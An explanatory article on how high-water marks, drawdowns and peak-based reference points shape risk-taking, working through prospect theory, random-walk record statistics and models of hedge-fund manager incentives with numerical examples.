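# High-water marks, drawdowns and peak-based reference points in risk-taking

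## What a high-water mark and a drawdown are, and how a past peak can change risk-taking

A high-water mark is the highest value an investment fund has reached. The fund has to rise above its old high before the manager earns a performance fee, which is a share (often 20%) of the gains beyond that level. A drawdown is the fall from the highest value so far to the current value, as a percentage of the highest value. Both are defined by a past peak, and a peak can change how much risk someone takes next. This can happen to a fund manager whose fee depends on the peak, a trader whose firm will close his account if he falls too far below it, or a private investor who still thinks of her shares as worth their peak price. Designers of automated trading agents face the same issue when they include a drawdown penalty in an agent's objective.

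People below a past peak may gamble to get back to it or become more cautious, depending on how the peak affects their pay, limits or feelings.

### One account, four measures

Suppose an account starts at 100, rises to 130 and falls to 104. Its running peak, the highest value so far, is 130, and its drawdown is (130 − 104)/130, or 20%. To get back to 130, the account must gain 26 on a base of 104, which is 25%. The percentage gain needed to recover from a drawdown is always larger than the drawdown, because the same amount is a bigger share of a smaller base. A drawdown of d requires a gain of d/(1 − d), so a 10% fall requires a gain of about 11% and a 50% fall requires a gain of 100%.

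A drawdown depends on the order of the values. An account that went 100, 104, 130 would have the same three values but no drawdown.

Maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown over a period, so it can't fall as the period gets longer. If the account now climbs to 140 and then slips to 126, its drawdown is 10%, but its maximum drawdown is still 20%.

Every account has a running peak, but a high-water mark (H) exists only where a fee contract uses one. The two can differ. If a contract compares values only at the end of each year, a new high in July would raise the running peak but not H. In the example, H is also 130. Studies of fund managers often use X, the fund's current value divided by H. Here X is 0.8, and it is 1 when the fund is at its mark.

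### Gains and losses from a reference point

The holder of this account is up 4 from the start and down 26 from the peak. Whether 104 feels like a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, the level from which a decision-maker measures gains and losses. The classical economic theory of choice has no reference point. It treats a $20 bet on a fair coin as a choice between present wealth W and an even chance of W + 20 or W − 20. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered this psychologically unrealistic, since people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses from a neutral position such as the status quo.

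Prospect theory, the alternative that the two psychologists developed, therefore works with a value function v(x), in which x is the distance from the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who decided again and again between a bet and a series of sure amounts. With the median estimates the function is

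v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent below 1 makes the curve concave for gains. Each further dollar gained adds a little less value than the one before, so a sure gain is worth more than a bet with the same average. The same exponent makes the curve convex for losses. Each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before, so a bet is preferable to a sure loss with the same average. The median student rated an even chance of losing $100 or nothing as no worse than a sure loss of $42, though the average loss is $50. When the chance of the larger outcome was at least one half, 87% of the students' choices about losses were risk-seeking and 88% of their choices about gains were risk-averse.

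The factor 2.25 means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. This makes people cautious about bets that can end on either side of the reference point. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $50 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $101.

### The same coin flip from 130 and from 104

Suppose the holder of the account at 104 can either leave it there or bet 26 on a fair coin toss. Heads brings the account to 130 and tails brings it to 78, so the average outcome is 104 whether or not the holder bets.

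With the peak of 130 as the reference point, refusing the flip means a sure loss of 26, with a value of −2.25 · 26^0.88, or −39.6. Heads returns the holder to the peak, with a value of 0. Tails is a loss of 52, with a value of −72.8, which is less than twice as bad as losing 26. The average of 0 and −72.8 is −36.4, which is better than −39.6, so the holder takes the flip.

With 104 as the reference point, standing still has a value of 0. Heads is a gain of 26, worth 17.6, and tails is a loss of 26, worth −39.6. The average is −11.0, and the holder refuses. Somebody who measures from the starting value of 100 also refuses:

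| Reference point | Value of standing still at 104 | Value of the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (the peak) | −39.6 | −36.4 | Flip |
| 104 (the present value) | 0 | −11.0 | Stand still |
| 100 (the start) | 3.4 | −7.1 | Stand still |

These figures leave out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that replaces the stated odds with subjective weights. With even odds, the weights change the figures but none of the three choices. They matter a good deal when the odds are lopsided. The students avoided risk in 80% of their choices about small chances of a loss (10% or less), so under the theory the same investor below a peak could both toss the coin and buy insurance against a crash.

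When the account is at 104, a holder who measures from 130 finds the flip modestly attractive. It is worth as much to them as a sure account value of about 106.3, so they would turn down a certain gift of 2 to toss the coin. A holder who measures from 104 would pay about 6 to avoid the flip, a stronger dislike than the other holder's attraction.

Even in this simplest model, being below a peak does not by itself make a holder seek risk, because the size of the bet matters too. For a holder at 104 who measures from a peak of 130, the most attractive fair coin flip has a stake of almost exactly 26, just enough to get back to the peak. The holder prefers stakes of up to about 39 to not betting, but refuses larger ones because more of the winnings fall on the flatter, gain side of the curve while the possible loss keeps growing. The limit is about one and a half times the distance to the peak,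 whatever that distance is. The same holder would therefore turn down the flip for 26 at 129 and accept it only once the account had fallen below about 113.

A larger gap is how people choose their reference point. The three rows of the table have the same wealth, odds and stakes, and differ only in that point. Tversky and Kahneman assign the choice to an earlier stage, which they call framing, and say that no formal theory of it exists. Their students judged dollar amounts on a screen, and none had watched their own account rise to 130 and fall back. The value function therefore predicts what follows if people measure from the peak, but the evidence on whether they do so comes from investors and house sellers.

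### How much of the time an account is below its peak

The three reference points in the table behave differently over time. The starting value never changes. The present value moves with the account, so a person who measures from it always has a gain or loss of zero. The running peak rises with every new high and never falls, so an account can be at or below its peak but never above it.

In a driftless random walk, each day's change is as likely to be up as down and does not depend on earlier days. An account that follows such a walk is at its peak on day n if no earlier value was higher. Read backwards from day n, this means that a walk starting from that day's value does not rise above it in n steps. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) gives the probability of this. If the account moves one unit up or down each day, and matching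 the old peak counts as being at the peak, the chance is about √(2/(πn)). If the daily changes can take any size, there are no ties and the chance is about 1/√(πn).

The chance that an account is at its peak shrinks slowly as the account ages. On day 10 it is roughly 25% for the coin-flip account and 18% for the other, on day 100 about 8% and 6%, and on day 250, the end of a trading year, 5% and 4%. Over the whole year the chances average about 9% and 7%, so the holder of either account spends, on average, more than nine days in ten below the peak.

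Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, proved that the number of new highs in a random walk does not depend on how the step sizes are distributed, provided the distribution is symmetric and continuous. Under these assumptions, an account with small daily changes and one with large daily changes are below their peaks equally often on average, but the depth of their drawdowns differs. The mean number of highs in N steps is (2N + 1) · C(2N, N)/4^N, where C(2N, N) is the number of ways to choose N things from 2N. For 250 days that is 17.9, counting the starting value as the first high.

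The number of new highs varies widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 13, nearly as large as the mean. The highs come in clusters with long gaps between them. Majumdar and Ziff also calculated that the longest wait for a new high takes up 63% of the period on average, or about 157 days of a trading year. In roughly one year in 28, the account never rises above its starting value.

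Real investments usually have some upward drift, which makes new highs more frequent. *Modeling record-breaking stock prices* (Wergen, 2013) approximates the chance of a new high on day n, for small drifts, as 1/√(πn) + c/(√2·σ), where c is the average daily change and σ is the typical size of the daily fluctuation around it. For an account whose expected yearly gain is half its yearly volatility, the second term adds about two percentage points, raising the share of days at a new high from 7% to about 9%. New highs become the norm only when the fluctuations are tiny compared with the drift, as in a savings account that pays interest, which is always at its peak.

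Actual share prices set somewhat fewer new highs than the formula predicts. Wergen counted the new highs of 366 stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January 1990 to March 2009, and found systematically fewer than a random walk with drift would produce. He included only companies that stayed in the index throughout, so a typical share probably set even fewer.

For a person who measures from the peak, a risky investment is almost always at a loss. On many days, though, it is only slightly below the peak, and winning an ordinary bet would carry it above the peak. The holder refuses such a bet because the value function is steeper for losses than for gains. The share of time below the peak is therefore an upper limit on how often such a person would want to gamble, and the true frequency is probably much lower.

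### Three things a peak can do

A peak can also matter to someone who feels nothing about it, because a contract or rule refers to it. With the account at 104 and the coin flip for 26, the same peak of 130 can then have different effects.

When the peak is a fee threshold, the manager earns a performance fee only on gains above it. Drechsler, in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, describes this as the main form of pay for managers of hedge funds, the lightly regulated funds that trade for institutions and wealthy clients. He says a company executive whose bonus depends on record earnings or a record share price is in a similar position. A manager whose fund is at 104 earns no performance fee by taking no risk or by winning the flip, which only brings the fund level with the mark. A larger bet might take it above 130, and if the bet fails he loses no fee he would otherwise have had. The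 fee alone therefore seems to reward more risk below the mark, and a bigger bet than the one that suits the holder in the coin-flip example. But in Drechsler's model, a manager with no fixed end date may raise risk as X falls or cut it steadily, depending among other things on when investors dismiss him and what he could earn elsewhere.

A loss limit uses the peak in the opposite way. Suppose a firm sets a drawdown floor, a rule that the account must stay above 75% of its running peak. On the first day the floor is 75, so the trader can lose 25. When the account reaches 130, the floor rises to 97.5, and it stays there when the account falls back. At 104 the trader is still ahead of where he began, but he can lose only 6.5 more. The flip for 26 would take the account to 78 half the time, below the floor, so he has to refuse it and make smaller bets. Such a limit directly reduces risk after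 a fall and gives the trader more room for losses after a new high.

A past peak can act as a psychological reference point without any contract. *At the Top of the Mind* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues, 2023), a study of share and home sales, assumes that owners tend to focus on the highest reference point available to them, so the current value is usually below it. Under the value function, an owner who does this would tend to take more risk after a moderate fall, or at least hold on to a risky asset she might otherwise have sold.

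A hedge-fund manager whose fund stands at 104 may at the same time have a high-water mark of 130, a loss limit at 97.5 and a private belief that the fund is "really" worth its old high. He earns a performance fee only if the fund rises more than 25%, and his loss limit allows a fall of 6.25%.

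## How the high-water-mark fee rewards risk over a short and a long horizon

A manager whose fund stands at 104, with a high-water mark of 130, may take more risk to reach his next performance fee. Whether he does depends largely on whether he cares about one year's fee or about all the fees he could earn in the years after it.

### What the contract pays

Hedge-fund managers usually collect a management fee of 1% or 2% of the fund's assets each year and a performance fee of 15% to 25% of new profits. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, give the example of George Soros's Quantum Fund, which charged 1% and 20%. In 1995 it returned 49% before fees on $3.7 billion, and the managers earned an estimated $393 million, most of it from the performance fee. In 1996 the fund lost 1.5%, and they earned only the management fee of $54 million. Most hedge funds charge the performance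 fee only on profits above a high-water mark. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* reports that roughly 85% of the funds reporting to one large data vendor had such a mark in 2020.

Suppose a fund stands at its mark of 130 and gains 10. The manager takes 20% of the gain, or 2, which leaves 138 in the fund, and the mark moves up to 140. The fund must then gain about 1.4% before the manager earns anything more. If the fund falls instead, the manager pays nothing back and the mark stays at 130.

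Goetzmann and his co-authors assume that the manager collects the fee at the moment of each new high. Real funds usually accrue it monthly and reset the mark quarterly or yearly. Investors in the same fund can also have different marks, because each one's mark is the highest value since they joined. Someone who bought in at 104 pays a fee on the first dollar of recovery, while someone who has held since 130 pays none until the fund rises above 130. The models below use one mark for all investors.

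Contracts lower the mark when investors withdraw money, so that a withdrawal does not count as a trading loss. If investors withdraw 10% of a fund worth 104, its value falls to 93.6 and the mark falls by the same 10%, from 130 to 117, which keeps the ratio of fund to mark at 0.8. Some contracts also raise the mark each year at the safe interest rate, so that the manager earns no performance fee for leaving the money in the bank. At a rate of 5%, the mark rises from 130 to 136.5 and a fund that earned only the safe rate rises from 104 to 109.2, so the ratio is again 0.8.

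Goetzmann and colleagues calculated what all future fees are worth on the day an investor joins. The total is likely to be 10% to 20% of the money invested, and it can reach 33%. Performance fees make up more of the total when the fund is volatile and when investors are likely to leave soon. The calculation holds volatility fixed, but a manager can choose it and gains when it is higher.

### One year with the fund at 104

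Suppose a manager will collect one performance fee at the end of the year and then leave, and he cares only about the expected size of that fee. His fund stands at 104 and the mark is 130. A safe investment at 5% brings the fund to 109.2, which earns him nothing. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 30% of the fund brings it to 135.2 or 72.8. If he wins, he earns 20% of the 5.2 above the mark, or 1.04, so his expected fee is 0.52.

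The investors can expect 109.2 from the safe investment and 103.48 from the flip, which is 104 less the fee. With the flip, they give up 5.72 on average so that the manager can gain 0.52, or eleven dollars for each dollar he earns.

Larger bets pay him more, and this is also true of a manager whose fund is already at the mark:

| Manager's choice for the year | Expected fee with the fund at 104 | Expected fee with the fund at 130 |
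|---|---|---|
| Safe 5% | 0 | 1.30 |
| Coin flip for 20% of the fund | 0 | 2.60 |
| Coin flip for 30% of the fund | 0.52 | 3.90 |
| Coin flip for 60% of the fund | 3.64 | 7.80 |

Moving from the safe investment to the 30% flip adds 0.52 to the expected fee when the fund is at 104 and 2.60 when it is at its mark of 130. For a bet of a given size, the one-year fee rewards risk most when the fund is at its mark. Below the mark, the reward is smaller, and small bets earn none because a 20% flip cannot carry the fund from 104 past 130. If the contract raises the mark to 136.5 over the year, even a winning 30% flip leaves the fund 1.3 short. The fee then gives a manager below the mark a reason to make large bets, but no reason to take slightly more risk.

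There is no limit to the size of bet the manager would like. A bet with a 1% chance of multiplying the fund by a hundred and a 99% chance of wiping out his investors gives him an expected fee of about 20.5, close to 20% of the whole fund.

### A risk-averse manager with one option

The one-year fee works like a call option, which pays the amount by which a price exceeds a fixed level, called the strike, and pays nothing otherwise. Here the strike is the high-water mark. Economists call such pay convex because its graph is flat below the strike and slopes upwards above it.

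Most managers dislike risk to their own income, which changes the result. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes betting a given fraction of his wealth. It is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome and 1 for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. NYU Stern's lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives* describe Carpenter's 2000 model, in which a risk-averse manager holds one such option, has some other wealth and trades continuously until a fixed date.

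Suppose the manager has a risk aversion of 1, has 10 of his own, and receives 20% of whatever the fund is worth above its high-water mark of 130 at the end. Plotted against the fund's final value, his satisfaction is flat up to 130 and then rises, at first steeply and then more slowly. A straight line drawn from the left end of the curve, where the fund is worth 0, is tangent to the curve at a fund value of about 282. Each point on this line gives his average satisfaction from a gamble between 0 and 282, and the line lies above the curve between those values. He therefore prefers such a gamble to a certain value equal to its average. He trades so that the fund ends the period either worthless or above 282, more than twice the mark.

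As the fund loses value, the share of its assets held in risky investments grows without limit, although the dollar amount of those investments shrinks towards zero. When the fund is far above the mark, the risky share settles at the level the manager would choose for his own money.

Close to the final date, a manager with a winning option can be more cautious than he would be with his own money. If the fund has reached 300, his wealth is 10 plus 20% of 170, or 44. The risky asset earns an average of 5 percentage points a year more than the safe rate, with a yearly volatility of 20%. A person with a risk aversion of 1 would hold 5%/(20%)², or 1.25 times his wealth, in this asset, borrowing the extra quarter. The manager therefore wants an exposure of 55. Each dollar the fund holds in the asset exposes him to 20 cents, so he puts 275 of the fund's 300 into it, or 0.92 times its assets. With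 a 40% share of the gains he would cut this to 0.81 times, because each dollar in the fund would then move his pay twice as much. In Carpenter's model, giving the manager more options always reduces the volatility he chooses, if the value of the assets stays the same.

Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, treated the question for pay schedules in general. If A(w) is the person's absolute risk aversion (his dislike of a bet of one dollar) at wealth w, and his wealth is f(x) when the fund is worth x, his dislike of a one-dollar bet inside the fund is

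A(f(x)) · f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x).

Convexity enters only through the last term, where it makes the manager bolder. The first term depends on how rich the schedule leaves him and how strongly his pay responds to the fund, and it can outweigh the last one. When the fund is worth 200, a plain 20% share of the whole fund brings the manager's wealth to 50, while the option brings it to 24. With a risk aversion of 1, A(w) is 1/w, so the option makes him about twice as averse to a small bet in the fund (0.0083 against 0.004). A convex contract can therefore make the same manager more cautious than a plain share would at one fund value and bolder at another.

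Hodder and Jackwerth (2007), in *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management*, similarly found that under a typical hedge-fund contract, a risk-averse manager with a one-year horizon takes risks that vary greatly with the fund's value. With several yearly evaluation periods, her risk-taking quickly becomes more moderate, provided the fund does reasonably well.

Jackwerth's later paper, *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*, finds that sudden shifts in risk near the mark no longer benefit a manager in the multi-year version of the model. Gambling for resurrection (raising risk after losses in the hope of getting back to the mark) can still occur when the fund's value is far below the mark, even though the manager is employed for longer.

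### A contract that never ends

Most hedge-fund contracts have no end date. In *High-water marks*, Panageas and Westerfield (2009) study a manager who expects to earn performance fees indefinitely. Like the one-year manager with the coin flips, he cares only about his average fees, yet he does not take unlimited risk. He keeps a constant fraction of the fund in the risky asset, however far the fund is below its mark. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that convex pay makes a manager seek risk only when it is combined with a finite horizon.

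Drechsler describes the contract as a series of call options in which each exercised option is replaced by one with a higher strike. A lucky gamble pays a large fee once, but it also raises the mark the fund must exceed to earn another. An unlucky gamble leaves less money on which to earn future fees, which matters to a manager with a long horizon but not to one with a one-year horizon.

The constant fraction follows from a short calculation, which the NYU Stern slides give in a more general form that Drechsler worked out. Let W be the fund's value, H the mark, and V the value to the manager of all his future fees. If W and H both double, all later fees double too, so V can have the form

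V = c · W^η · H^(1−η),

where c is a constant and η is a number between 0 and 1 that the calculation must find. Below the mark, random movements change W and leave H alone. Let π be the exposure, the amount in the risky asset as a multiple of the fund's assets. If μ is the asset's expected return, r the safe rate and σ the asset's volatility, the risky position makes V grow on average at the yearly rate

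η · π · (μ − r) − ½ · η · (1 − η) · π² · σ².

The first part is the benefit of the extra return. The second is the cost of volatility, which exists because V rises less than in proportion to W. The exposure that makes the difference largest is

π = (μ − r)/σ² ÷ (1 − η).

The exposure does not depend on W or H, so a fund at its mark has the same exposure as one 20% or 60% below it.

Substituting this exposure into the growth rate gives ω · η/(1 − η), where ω is half the square of the Sharpe ratio (μ − r)/σ, the asset's extra return per unit of volatility. This growth has to make up for what the manager loses by waiting. The rate of that loss, δ, is his discount rate plus the yearly chance that the fund closes plus the rate of withdrawals, minus the safe rate. The safe rate is subtracted because the mark rises with it. Setting the growth equal to δ gives η = δ/(δ + ω).

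With μ − r = 5% and σ = 20%, (μ − r)/σ² is 1.25 and ω is 0.03125. For example, a discount rate of 10%, a closure risk of 5%, withdrawals of 8% and a safe rate of 3% give a δ of 0.2, so η is about 0.865 and the exposure is 9.25.

The same η determines how much less the fund is worth to the manager when it is below the mark. With the mark at 130, a fund at 104 is worth 0.8^0.865, or about 82%, as much to him as a fund at 130. A further 20% fall would reduce its value to him by the same proportion. Because a given percentage loss always has the same proportional effect, he has no reason to change the fraction he bets.

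To keep a constant exposure of this size, he still has to sell after losses. When the fund is at 104, it holds 962 in the risky asset. If the asset falls by 1%, the fund falls to about 94 and its holding to 952, so he must sell about 79 of the asset to return to 9.25 times the fund's value. Someone who watched only his dollar positions would think he had cut risk after the loss, even though his percentage exposure had not changed.

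### Constant exposure at nine times the fund's assets

An exposure of 9.25 means borrowing 8.25 dollars for every dollar investors have put in, and gives the fund a yearly volatility of 185%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, and before fees, the fund gains about 59% a year more than the safe investment, but a few enormous successes raise that average. In the median year the fund loses 71% relative to the safe investment, so a fund that starts at 104 ends near 30.

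An ordinary investor with a risk aversion of 1 would hold 1.25 times his wealth in this asset. This is the Kelly strategy, which gives the highest long-run growth rate. The manager's effective risk aversion is 1 − η, or 0.135, meaning that he chooses the same exposure as an ordinary investor with that risk aversion.

Written another way, the exposure is (μ − r)/σ² + 2δ/(μ − r), which shows where its size comes from. In the example the two parts are 1.25 and 8. The second part comes entirely from impatience, and it grows when the asset's extra return is small:

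| Extra return μ − r | Volatility σ | δ | Exposure, times assets | Fund's yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.16 | 7.65 | 153% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.20 | 9.25 | 185% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.30 | 13.25 | 265% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.20 | 16.63 | 333% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.20 | 8.31 | 333% |

A manager whose asset earns half the excess return takes almost twice the exposure, whereas ordinary investors take less risk when the opportunity is poorer. The manager wants his next fee soon, and when the asset earns little, he can reach it quickly only through volatility.

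A more patient manager would take less risk, but the model does not allow him to be patient enough to behave like a real manager. The value of his future fees is finite only if η · (1 + k) is greater than 1, where k is the performance fee. With a 20% fee, this means that δ must be more than five times ω, and the exposure must be more than six times (μ − r)/σ², which is 7.5 in the example.

The long-horizon result shows that a fee with a high-water mark need not make a manager take more risk after losses. His overall risk may still be too high, as in the example, where the fund would probably be ruined within a few years. The manager in the model also keeps his job after any loss, whereas real investors often dismiss managers after large drawdowns.

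Whether the fee encourages or discourages risk also depends on how often the mark resets. Panageas and Westerfield assume it resets immediately at every new high. If a fund instead settles once a year, the manager faces a series of short horizons within a long contract. Late in the year his choice resembles the coin flip at 104, except that he also cares what the fund will be worth in January. Hodder and Jackwerth's multi-year model includes yearly settlements, which may be why managers far below the mark still gamble in it.

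### When the long-horizon manager dislikes risk

Guasoni and Obloj (2016), in *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks*, gave the manager a long horizon and an ordinary dislike of risk. He too chooses a constant exposure. If his own relative risk aversion is γ, he behaves as if it were

k + (1 − k) · γ,

a weighted average of 1 and γ, with the fee as the weight on 1. Under a 20% fee, a risk aversion of 3 becomes 2.6 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

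Every time the fund's investments raise it 1% above its old high, the manager takes a fifth of the gain and the mark rises by 0.8%. (Here the contract sets the mark at the fund's value after the fee, unlike in the example at the start.) Over many years the mark therefore grows like the gross investment result raised to the power 0.8. The manager's total fees grow with the mark, so they also rise less than proportionally with the gross result. If his satisfaction from pay w varies as w^(1−γ), it varies as the gross result raised to the power 0.8 · (1 − γ), which is equivalent to having a risk aversion of 0.2 + 0.8γ over the gross result.

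With the asset from the earlier example, a cautious manager with γ = 3 would invest 42% of his own money in it but invests 48% of the fund. A bold manager with γ = 0.5 would invest 2.5 times his own money but invests about 2.1 times the fund. The fee makes the cautious manager slightly bolder and the bold one slightly more cautious, and it does not affect a manager with γ = 1. These shifts are small compared with the exposure of 9.25, most of which comes from assuming that the manager is indifferent to risk. Even this formula gives a manager with γ close to 0 an effective risk aversion of about 0.2 and an exposure of about 6.25.

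Over a long horizon, the result holds even if the manager can offset his fees by trading in a private account. He could use the account to sell short the assets that the fund holds, and then take more risk with his investors' money. Carpenter's model needs to exclude this, because a manager who could hedge the option completely would make the fund as volatile as possible. Guasoni and Wang (2018), in *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments*, gave the manager a private account and found that, over that horizon, he does not use it to hedge and takes the same exposure in the fund as he would without it. When the fund is well below its mark, its daily movements do not move the mark, so a short position protects his fees poorly. It also costs him money as long as the assets rise on average.

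Guasoni and Wang proved this for a risk aversion of up to 1 and expect it to hold above that. They leave open how many years count as a long horizon. The same mathematical approximation works well with horizons of two years and of about twenty years in two other portfolio problems, but nobody had estimated the horizon needed for this one. This matters because Guasoni and Wang recommend lengthening managers' horizons with longer lock-ups (periods in which investors can't withdraw), deferred pay and clawbacks (the return of fees already paid). A lock-up of two or three years could be enough, or it could leave most of the short-horizon problem in place.

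### A management fee that shrinks with the fund

In the Panageas and Westerfield model, a manager with an infinite horizon takes the same risk at every distance from the mark. Braun and Roche (2017), in *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure*, changed one element of this model by adding a management fee, a yearly percentage of the fund's current assets. Their manager also has an infinite horizon, cares only about his average payoff and cannot lose his job through poor performance. They proved that his risk exposure rises as the fund falls below its mark, and that it rises faster the further the fund falls. The peer-reviewed version, *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* by Braun, Riutort and Roche, has the same result.

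Drechsler's model also has a management fee, but he calculates it as a percentage of the mark. Without the threat of dismissal, this fee doesn't depend on what the manager does today, so it gives him no reason to vary his exposure, which stays constant. A fee on current assets, by contrast, falls when the fund falls. Braun and Roche explain that a manager far below his mark is in more of a hurry to rebuild the fund because his management fee has shrunk and his performance fee is a long way off. In their simulations, the management fee also makes him willing to take more risk at every distance from the mark, because it insures part of his income.

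They also treat the high-water mark differently from Drechsler. He lowers the mark when the fund pays the management fee, so the fee does not affect the ratio of the fund's value to the mark. They leave the mark unchanged because the fee is a loss to the client. A fund that earns no return therefore falls further below its mark each year by the amount of the fee.

The rise in exposure is very small for any drawdown a real fund is likely to survive. Braun and Roche's standard example has a management fee of 2%, a performance fee of 20%, an extra return of 4% and a volatility of 25%. If nobody withdraws money, their equations give an exposure of about 7.68 times assets at the mark and 7.69 at 20% below it. Exposure approaches its upper limit of 8.18 only as the fund's value goes to zero. Without the management fee, exposure would be 7.27 at any drawdown, so the fee adds about 0.4 at the mark,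 while a 20% drawdown adds about 0.01.

Raising the performance fee lowers the manager's exposure, because a manager who gains a larger share of each new high also has more reason to move the mark up in small steps. If the fund passes its mark by 10%, a 20% fee leaves it needing a 1.9% gain to reach the new mark, and a 40% fee leaves it needing 3.8%. The fee rate does not appear in the Panageas and Westerfield formula.

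## How dismissal, outside options and withdrawals change a manager's risk below the mark

In a 2011 working paper, later published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Drechsler added dismissal to Panageas and Westerfield's long-horizon model. The manager still cares only about his average payoff, but investors dismiss him when X, the ratio of the fund's value to its high-water mark, falls to a termination point C. He then receives an outside payoff, which could be the value of starting another fund or of having free time.

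The outside payoff is proportional to the mark, because someone who has run a large fund probably has better prospects than someone who has run a small one. It is easiest to measure as a fraction g of the job's value to the manager when the fund is at its mark. If g is 0.5, dismissal leaves him half as well off as he was at the mark. If g were 1 or more, he would leave at once.

Suppose investors dismiss a manager when C falls to 0.7, which is a fund value of 91 if the mark is 130. Once his fund has dropped from 130 to 104, he is further from his next performance fee, and more risk would shorten the expected wait. But he can now lose only 12.5% of the fund before investors dismiss him, compared with 30% at 130, which is a reason to take less risk.

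### Betting only the money above the termination point

Without the threat of dismissal, the value of the job varies as X^η, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the manager's impatience and on the quality of his investments. In Drechsler's solution it varies as (X − D0)^η, if there is no management fee and no random closure. The best exposure is then

π = (μ − r)/σ² ÷ (1 − η) × (X − D0)/X.

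The part before the multiplication sign is the constant exposure of the long-horizon model. As X falls, the last fraction shrinks if D0 is positive, so the manager takes less risk, and grows if D0 is negative, so he takes more. If D0 is zero, his exposure stays constant.

The formula for D0 is

D0 = (C − q)/(1 − q), with q = g^(1/η).

To a manager who cannot be dismissed, a fund at ratio X is worth X^η times what it is worth at the mark. So q is the ratio at which running a fund without the threat of dismissal would be worth as much to him as the outside payoff. If q is below C, such a fund would still be worth more to him than the payoff at the termination point, so he cuts risk to protect his job. If q is above C, he would rather have the payoff, so he raises risk.

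With no outside payoff, D0 equals C. The manager's position in dollars is then a fixed multiple of the money above the termination point. With the fund at 130 this is 39, and at 104 it is 13, so a 20% drawdown makes him cut his dollar position by two-thirds. As a percentage of the fund's assets, his exposure relative to what it was at the mark is

(X − D0)/(X · (1 − D0)),

which is 74% at X = 0.9, 42% at 0.8 and zero at 0.7. In the model this manager never reaches the termination point. He can trade at every moment and prices never jump, so he always has time to cut his position. A real fund can lose 10% overnight.

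The earlier example had an extra return of 5%, a volatility of 20% and an η of 0.865, which gave a constant exposure of 9.25 times the fund's assets. Adding a termination point of 0.7 gives these exposures:

| Outside payoff, as a share of the job's value at the mark | D0 | X = 1 | X = 0.9 | X = 0.8 | X = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
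| 50% | 0.46 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 73.5% | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.25 | 9.25 |

The threat of dismissal also lowers the exposure of a manager who has lost nothing. With no outside payoff, his exposure at the mark is less than a third of what it would be if he could not lose his job. A better outside payoff raises his exposure at every ratio and makes him cut it less sharply after losses. A more lenient termination point does the same. If investors waited until X fell to 0.5 before dismissing him, a manager with no outside payoff would keep 75% of his exposure after a 20% drawdown instead of 42%.

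The cuts grow with the drawdown. The manager in the top row cuts his exposure by 26% when the fund falls 10% below its mark, and cuts what remains by 44% when it falls by another 10% of the mark. Drechsler suggests that this may help explain why hedge funds cut their positions in the "quant crisis" of 2007 and at the start of the financial crisis in 2008. If many funds lose money at the same time, they all sell, and they sell more sharply when the losses are larger.

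### How little room there is for gambling

In Drechsler's other case, D0 is negative and the manager takes more risk the further the fund falls. He says the increase accelerates near the termination point. Its size is limited because the manager's future fees must have a finite value. In the long-horizon model, this required η · (1 + k) to be greater than 1, where k is the performance fee. With dismissal, η · (1 + k) must be greater than 1 − D0. Since η is below 1, −D0 must be smaller than k.

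With a 20% fee, D0 therefore cannot go below −0.2. Even at this limit, exposure is only 4% higher at X = 0.8 than at the mark, and 7% higher at X = 0.7. The formula gives a steep rise further down, to 2.5 times the exposure at the mark when X is 0.1, and Drechsler's graph of the gambling case extends that far, but few investors would wait until a fund had lost 90% of its peak value. In the example with an η of 0.865, the limit is −0.038, and exposure at X = 0.7 is at most 1.6% higher than at the mark. Random closures and management fees would lower the limit further.

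For a manager to gamble, his outside payoff must also be implausibly large. When D0 is negative, the finite-value condition makes the job at the mark worth more than the mark, so a manager with a mark of 130 expects future fees worth more than 130. His outside payoff must be more than 70% of that, or more than 91, so he would receive more for losing the fund than the fund contains at that moment. In the example, the payoff would have to be about 500. Goetzmann and his co-authors, who held a fund's volatility fixed, valued all future fees at no more than about a third of the money invested. The values here are much larger because a manager with a profitable strategy and no borrowing limit can expect enormous average gains.

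A patient manager does not gamble in this model. If η is below 0.83, future fees have a finite value only if D0 is positive. The long-horizon model had to exclude such managers, but the threat of dismissal makes their fees finite, and their exposures look more like those of real funds. In one of Drechsler's examples, the extra return is 6%, volatility is 16%, the termination point is 0.6 and the outside payoff is 35%. His formulas then give an exposure of 1.7 at the mark, falling to 1.2 at X = 0.8, 0.8 at X = 0.7 and 0.2 at X = 0.6.

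### Investors who withdraw after losses

Steady withdrawals make a manager less patient, and therefore bolder, because money he preserves for later years may no longer be in the fund by then. If withdrawals speed up after a loss, he takes more risk at the point where they do. Drechsler supposes that investors withdraw at a low rate while X is above a threshold and at a higher rate below it. The manager's exposure then jumps when X falls below the threshold.

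Exposure jumps by a factor equal to δ below the threshold divided by δ above it. Here δ is the rate at which the manager discounts his future fees, which includes the withdrawal rate. In Drechsler's example, the manager's own discount rate is 3%, the safe rate is 1%, and withdrawals rise from 2% to 10% a year when X falls to 0.8. This raises δ from 4% to 12%, so exposure triples.

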